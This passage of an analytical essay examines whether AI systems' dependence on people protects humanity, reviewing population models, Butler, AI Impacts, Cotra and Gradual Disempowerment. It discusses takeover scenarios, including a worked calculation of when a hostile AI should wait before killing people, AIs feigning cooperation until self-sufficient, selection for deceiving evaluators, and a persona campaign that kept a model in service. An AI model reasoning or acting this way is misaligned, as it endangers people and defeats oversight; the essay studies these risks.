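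That figure depends on the chosen starting point and parameters, and nobody has measured the parameters. Lo and Zhao note that there is no record of the kind of shared failure that p describes. To test how much their guesses matter, they drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, always assuming that AI systems could not repair themselves and that exposure was unlimited. The favored share exceeded the required share in 2.4 percent of the combinations. With more frequent shocks, better targeting, help that takes fewer resources and a lower required share, it did so in 99.7 percent. With the original ranges, adding a reward in ordinary times worth 20 percent of an instance's output raised the proportion from 2.4 to 36.4 percent. The model therefore cannot be used to predict whether people would survive, but the results suggest that rewards in ordinary times could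 matter a great deal.

### What the model leaves out

In these equations, people affect the AI population only after a shock, unless they also provide rewards. If no people were left, the AI population would keep growing at its normal rate until the next failure. Today's AI systems need people's work all the time, so even h_A = 0 represents far less dependence than they have now. With realistic dependence, AI numbers would start to fall as soon as people could no longer keep the machines running.

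The equations also contain no self-limitation, so when Lo and Zhao prove that the two populations can coexist, they mean that both grow without limit, the result that Robert May called silly in models of mutualism. The formula for the favored share would still hold if crowding were added, as long as crowding reduced every lineage's normal growth by the same proportion, but the results about population numbers might not.

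An older model includes such limits. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines as two populations that supply labor and use up part of what the economy produces. Production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Machines with low productivity compete with people for resources, while more productive machines are symbiotic with people.

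Korinek also shows that an economy of machines alone is possible. Machines that accumulate scarce resources faster than people do could leave too little for human subsistence. Proposed remedies include a guaranteed subsistence income and property rights reserved for humans. People could lose out to machines that do them no direct harm, a possibility Lo and Zhao include only as part of v.

The insurance in Lo and Zhao's main model works because some instances of an AI lineage help while others replicate. Copies of one model may instead all act alike, and Lo and Zhao find that selection then favors either full help or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, their formula gives an autonomy threshold of about 0.6 percent of the human capacity instead of 20 percent. Below this threshold every instance helps, which is better for people than one in five helping, but a very small capacity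 for self-repair is enough to end all help.

The model also requires AI systems to pass their behavior on to their successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, doubts that AI inheritance will resemble biological inheritance, because an AI may design a successor that has little in common with itself. In Harris's model, AI systems propose new designs and people decide how much computing power each design receives. A lineage's long-run success again depends on growth multiplied across generations, but also on how well it designs successors. Without further assumptions, the systems need not become better at winning resources, and if deceiving human evaluators wins them more resources, selection favors deception as well as real ability.

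Selection may be too slow to matter. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations that had become mostly helpful under human control, then removed that control. The populations typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or at least 150 years, to approach the favored share, whereas developers can change a model's behavior within months. But the simulations of human survival assume that AI behavior adjusts to the favored share immediately.

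In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue that competition among AI systems need not produce selfish ones, because people with foresight choose which systems to develop and can select for docility and obedience, as breeders did with domestic animals. They agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Lo and Zhao's results are compatible with this view. A breeder in effect targets rewards accurately and controls most of what the animals need to reproduce, and those conditions also favor helpful behavior in Lo and Zhao's model.

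Neither population in Lo and Zhao's model can plan. People who foresaw the problem could agree in advance to restore only helpful systems and keep enough capacity in reserve to make the promise worth something. AI systems that foresaw it could help people only for as long as the systems needed restoration. Planning could thus strengthen the incentive to help or end the help much faster than selection would.

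### A model of mutualism under governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts from mutualism instead of natural selection. Every person and AI system in the model has a level of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and each AI system also has a level of development. If x is the list of all these levels, they change according to

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

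The constant b represents outside support. The matrix A is the sum of self-regulation, governance and conflict, minus the benefits that people and AI systems provide to each other. The cubic term slows growth more strongly at high levels, much as worsening crowding would.

A version with one human level, x, one AI level, y, and equal coefficients shows how this works:

dx/dt = b − kx + wy − νx³

dy/dt = b − ky + wx − νy³

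Here k combines self-regulation, governance and conflict, and w is the mutual benefit. If k is larger than w, there is only one equilibrium, and both levels approach it from any starting point. Chakraborty proves the general version, which requires the weakest combined restraint to exceed the strongest mutual benefit. For two identical species, the linear model of mutualism likewise requires self-limitation to outweigh the benefit from the partner.

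Chakraborty concludes that governance makes stable coexistence easier to achieve. This follows almost directly from modelling governance as a restraint, since anything that raises k has the same effect. Conflict also raises k, so by this test a society with more conflict is more stable.

Stability also does not show whether people are doing well. Without the cubic term, both levels settle at b/(k − w). With b = 1 and w = 0.5, they settle at 2 when k is 1 and at 0.67 when k is 2, so the pair with more restraint is more stable but worse off.

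The proof that an equilibrium always exists requires the cubic brake on every level, but the model defines it only for AI development. Without the brake, the levels can grow without limit if the mutual benefit is larger than the restraint, as in Gause and Witt's equations.

Chakraborty's simulations use a smaller set of equations for human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. The coexistence index is high when the first three are high and conflict is low. The domination index measures how far AI has gained at the expense of people and governance.

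| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance scores badly partly because the index counts AI development as a good in itself. Someone who cared only about avoiding domination would rate excessive governance as highly as moderate governance.

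With moderate governance, the outcome still depended on the starting point. Of 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI and 7 percent to a state with little benefit for either side. (Lo and Zhao's 52 percent is unrelated, since they counted sequences of shocks.) AI dominated mainly when its development started high, and stronger initial governance rarely prevented this. The stability theorem does not cover these runs, because it applies only when every starting point leads to the same equilibrium.

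Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency, not measurements of real societies. The levels do not yet have measurable units, and the people and AI systems in the model cannot bluff, hide information or change strategy.

The general equations also rule out the outcomes that matter most for a population that needs another. The effect of a human level on an AI level always equals the effect of that AI level on the human level, so neither side can gain directly from the other's loss, as a parasite does. Outside support arrives at a constant rate however low a level falls, so neither side can die out for lack of the other.

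## Whether AI's dependence on people protects people

Samuel Butler expected machines to gain power until a person was to a machine what a horse or a dog is to a person. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he thought that machines "will treat us kindly" because they would depend on people. He reasoned that people depend on their animals and on the whole treat them well. Machines would need people to build, fuel and repair them, and to turn scrapped machines into new ones.

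Butler thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce, and he expected people to help them do so because people would profit from it. He also thought people could be treated kindly and still not be free. He believed machines would eventually rule the world, and he ended his letter by calling for people to destroy every machine.

The comparison with livestock is less comforting than Butler made it sound. People who need cattle keep the herd going but slaughter individual animals, and farmers kept far fewer horses once they had tractors.

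AI Impacts makes a narrower argument, about survival rather than kindness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would then lose too, because power plants would stop and nobody would replace the graphics chips it runs on, which last about five to seven years.

AI Impacts also answers several objections:

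- **The AI could practice the necessary skills first.** People would notice an AI that was making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one that was lying about its goals.
- **It could persuade or force people to help.** It would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, spread around the world, which is much harder than winning over a small group.
- **It might not care about surviving.** An AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people. AI Impacts concedes that some humans do commit murder-suicide, so this danger does not disappear.

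### What the argument rules out, and for how long

If the argument is right, an AI that has long-term goals and understands what it needs will not deliberately kill everyone as long as it cannot replace the people who supply it. The argument does not cover accidents, an AI that overestimates its own abilities, or people who use AI to kill.

AI's dependence on people also does not protect most people from being killed. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Thirty million is about 0.4 percent of the world's population. Even if each of them relied on ten others for food, housing and medical care, both groups together would be about 4 percent.

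The protection against AI killing everyone lasts at most until AI systems become self-sufficient, which Cotra expects within about ten years and Lee expects much later. It could end sooner, because an AI would not need a working chip plant right away. If graphics chips failed at a constant rate and lasted six years on average, one in a hundred would still work after about 28 years, so an AI that could manage with a hundredth of its chips would have that long to learn to make more.

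An AI would have much less time before it needed people for power and repairs, since backup generators run out of fuel within days. The protection could therefore end once robots can keep a small number of machines powered and repaired, even if they cannot yet run a whole industrial economy. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected more generally that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's position and so overlooks partial solutions.

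### Ruling people while still needing them

Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for essential physical work. Human rulers have always been in this position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. This dependence gives soldiers and officials the chance to refuse orders, and regimes that fail to meet basic needs eventually collapse, but dependence on people has not prevented rulers from committing genocide.

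The workers' power would depend on how many of them the AI systems need. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important. AI Impacts' answer about persuasion is then much weaker.

Suppose one person in 10,000 would willingly work for an AI that had seized power. That is about 800,000 people worldwide, far fewer than 30 million but far more than a thousand. If the work required a skill that only one person in a thousand has, about 800 of these volunteers would have it. An AI that could direct unskilled workers step by step would not face that limit.

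Cotra argues that companies in the AI industry want to automate their own work, so the number of people needed could fall without any AI scheming to reduce it. AI companies could also take over parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate.

This weakens AI Impacts' point about detection. People would notice an AI learning to run a chip plant, but they would not take it as a warning if the plant's owner had told the AI to learn. AI Impacts says that asking an AI to prove it could build copies of itself would be obviously dangerous, but companies that automate mines, factories and power stations one at a time would be testing much the same abilities in stages.

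### An AI that can wait

In the population models, an exploiter responds only to present conditions and can destroy a partner it needs. An AI that plans ahead is less likely to make this mistake, which protects people for a while. But it could also foresee a time when it no longer needs people, and cooperate until then.

Whether an AI that would prefer a world without people should wait before killing them depends on the risk that they shut it down or replace it first. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of surviving if it kills everyone now, and a 90 percent chance if it does so in ten years. Waiting is the better choice unless that risk exceeds about 14 percent a year. If its chance of surviving now were only 1 percent, the threshold would be about 36 percent a year.

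Dependence therefore deters most when it is nearly complete. As it weakens, a hostile AI has reason to act early if it faces a high risk of being shut down. If the risk is low, it can wait, and its good behavior in the meantime is little evidence of what it will do later. Cotra suggests watching instead for attempts by AI systems to become more self-sufficient, which are more informative.

### People who help willingly

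Some people already work on behalf of AI systems without being paid or threatened. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) described users who believed that a persona had awakened in their chatbot. Lopez searched at least several hundred accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. The cases became common in April 2025, and most began with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

These users published the persona's writings and campaigned for AI rights. Many also spread prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or saved a persona so it could continue on another company's model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, a campaign by users brought it back within days.

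Lopez considers most of these personas parasitic because they reinforced users' false beliefs, though some cases seemed harmless and one persona may have prevented a suicide. Her report cannot show how common the pattern is because it covers people who posted in public and has no comparison group of similar users whose chatbots had no such effect.

One commenter argued that parasitism was the wrong comparison because users who think they are helping a sentient being in distress are acting out of misguided altruism. The commenter said that calling them hosts is like describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host's good motives do not make a parasite harmless, and that the chatbots had also inflated users' sense of their own importance.

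Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, extends the biological analogy in *Persona Parasitology*. Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of ideas that spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A sincere and friendly persona can therefore belong to a harmful pattern.

How much harm the pattern does should depend on how it spreads. A pattern that relies on a long relationship with a user needs that user to stay well. One that spreads through the training data of future models needs the user only long enough to upload some text. If it spreads directly between AI systems, nothing selects against harming people, much as a parasite with a reservoir host can kill its other hosts and still persist. Douglas predicted that distinct strains would develop for different routes. If the pattern still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against the comparison with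 parasites.

The users helped keep an AI model in service, whatever their motives, and it is unclear whether any AI system planned this. But writing posts and petitioning a company take far less skill and commitment than running a power plant for an AI that has seized control.

### When institutions stop needing people

People also depend on AI, which makes it harder for them to threaten to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that stopping an AI system can harm even people who have the legal right and the physical means to do it. Keeping human experts and backup systems reduces that harm. People may also fail to see when they should step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people who oversee AI systems often trust them too much.

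Kulveit and colleagues agree with Butler that dependence protects people, but the dependence they have in mind is that of economies, states and cultures. These serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labor and thought. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both kinds of influence:

- **The economy:** consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and people can spend mainly because employers need their work. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want.
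- **The state:** a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need for educated and cooperative citizens, much like governments that live on oil revenue. Automated police and soldiers would also remove the chance that human ones might refuse an order.
- **Culture:** an ideology that badly harmed its followers used to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading it.

This can happen without a conflict or an AI that wants power. Companies and governments replace people because they gain from it, and those that hold back fall behind the rest. Some remedies only move the problem. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

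This loss of influence could begin long before AI systems are self-sufficient, because it happens job by job. Until they are self-sufficient, AI systems would not survive killing everyone, but their dependence on people would not help people keep their wages or political power.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by reducing the demand that pays for AI investment, or by leading voters to restrict AI while their votes still count.

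### Gains from trade and the cost of living

AI systems that no longer needed people might still gain by trading with them. The economist David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two parties can both benefit from trade even if one is better at everything. What matters is how much of one product each must give up to make another. In this invented example, an AI system is better than a person at both writing software and making repairs:

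| | Units of software per hour | Repairs per hour | Software given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The person and the AI system both gain if the person makes repairs and the AI system buys them at any price between 0.2 and 2 units of software per repair. The person can earn up to 10 units an hour this way, ten times what they would earn by writing software. In population-model terms, the AI system would be a facultative mutualist, which can live alone but does better with a partner.

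The standard objection is that these gains may not be enough to live on. Suppose the land and energy needed to support a person for each hour of work could instead run the AI system for 12 minutes. The system would produce 20 units of software in that time, so its owner could pay up to 20 units for those resources, while the person can pay at most 10.

Further progress makes this worse. If the AI system becomes ten times as productive at both tasks, it still gives up 2 units of software for each repair it does, so the person's highest possible wage is still 10. But the owner can now pay up to 200 for the land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues describe this outcome for a whole economy, in which output grows while necessities become too expensive for people.

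People who owned the land and energy could live off them or rent them out. Their survival would then depend on owning and defending property instead of on working. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who feared that people might become too weak to defend it. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. English landowners, for example, lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

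The trade argument also assumes that AI systems would buy what they want rather than take it. Trade gives them a reason to prefer that people stay alive if resources are plentiful, but a much weaker one if people occupy land or use energy that the AI systems could put to better use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which charts how people could lose their jobs and then the means to survive, concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing AI's spread through society and meeting people's needs directly.

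### Keeping some work in human hands

If dependence protects people, they could try to preserve it. Readers of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, debated banning robots as dexterous as humans so that computers would always need people to maintain them. The reader who proposed the ban accepted that it would have a huge economic cost.

Another reader preferred to allow such robots if a person on site controlled them, with up to ten robots per operator. A fleet of 100 million robots would then need 10 million people, far too many for an AI to replace with a few defectors. But inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a robot was secretly taking orders over the internet, and could more easily check how dexterous it was.

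Either rule would give people more time and preserve some jobs and bargaining power, which would also slow the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. But AI systems could still rule people whose labor they needed. Operators who simply did what an AI told them would add little protection, so people would also have to keep the skill and authority to refuse.

Consumers would pay higher prices, and workers would go on doing dangerous jobs in mines and on power lines. Countries that adopted the rule would also be at a disadvantage to those that didn't. If a rival's robot fleet doubled every year, a country that froze its own for five years would end up with one robot for every 32 of the rival's, even if the two had started with equal fleets.

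RAND, an American research organization, considers combining highly capable AI with mobile, dexterous robots a possible weakness of the whole system. It finds that nearly all, if not all, broad restrictions on such combinations would endanger economic competitiveness. It recommends designing robots to be safe from the start, favoring specialized designs, setting security standards and banning some combinations of abilities.

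Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The incentive to evade a rule grows with the value of the activity it forbids, and if only some countries comply, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. The researchers still think such limits could be important steps toward something more durable.

Competitors would be more likely to follow if they could verify that others were complying. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting the computing power that AI systems can use, because advanced chips depend on so few suppliers that governments could control the supply chain. Robots are harder to control this way. Chinese companies already make nearly all humanoid robots, so a ban without China would have little effect on world supply, and many of the parts have other uses.

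Lee prefers to prevent AI from controlling weapons and other critical infrastructure. This would sacrifice less than banning dexterous robots and would address the danger of AI rule more directly. But it faces the same competitive pressure, particularly in the military.

### Where the comparison with other species fails

People design AI systems, own them and choose which ones to run, which favors people as long as they use that control. But owners also profit from removing the need for human workers. Butler noticed both effects. He wrote that usefulness to people had acted as natural selection among machines, and he expected people's interests to lead them to make machines that could reproduce.

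AI systems also do not form one population with one interest, which helps people. Systems from rival companies could expose or block one another, and an AI that waited for independence might lose its chance when its owner replaced it. But the deterrent AI Impacts describes works only on an AI that cares about what would happen after people were gone. A system that cared only about finishing a short task would have no such reason to hold back, and if it were capable enough, the restraint of other systems would not protect people.

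People's interests also differ. An owner may gain by replacing workers, and a government may gain by replacing soldiers. AI systems can therefore need people in general without needing any particular person, and some people will side with AI systems against other people.

A collapse of the power grid would also be less final for AI systems than extinction is for a species, because a model stored on a drive needs no electricity and could run again years later if someone restarted it. This weakens the deterrent that dependence on people provides against an attack that would leave some of them alive to rebuild the grid. It makes little difference if the attack would kill everyone and no robots could do the work.

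In the population models, a species that becomes independent of its partner does not harm it for that reason alone. Likewise, AI systems that became self-sufficient would have one less reason to keep people alive, but self-sufficiency would not give them a reason to kill people. Much would then depend on the goals developers had given them, and on who controlled the land and energy that people and AI systems could both use.
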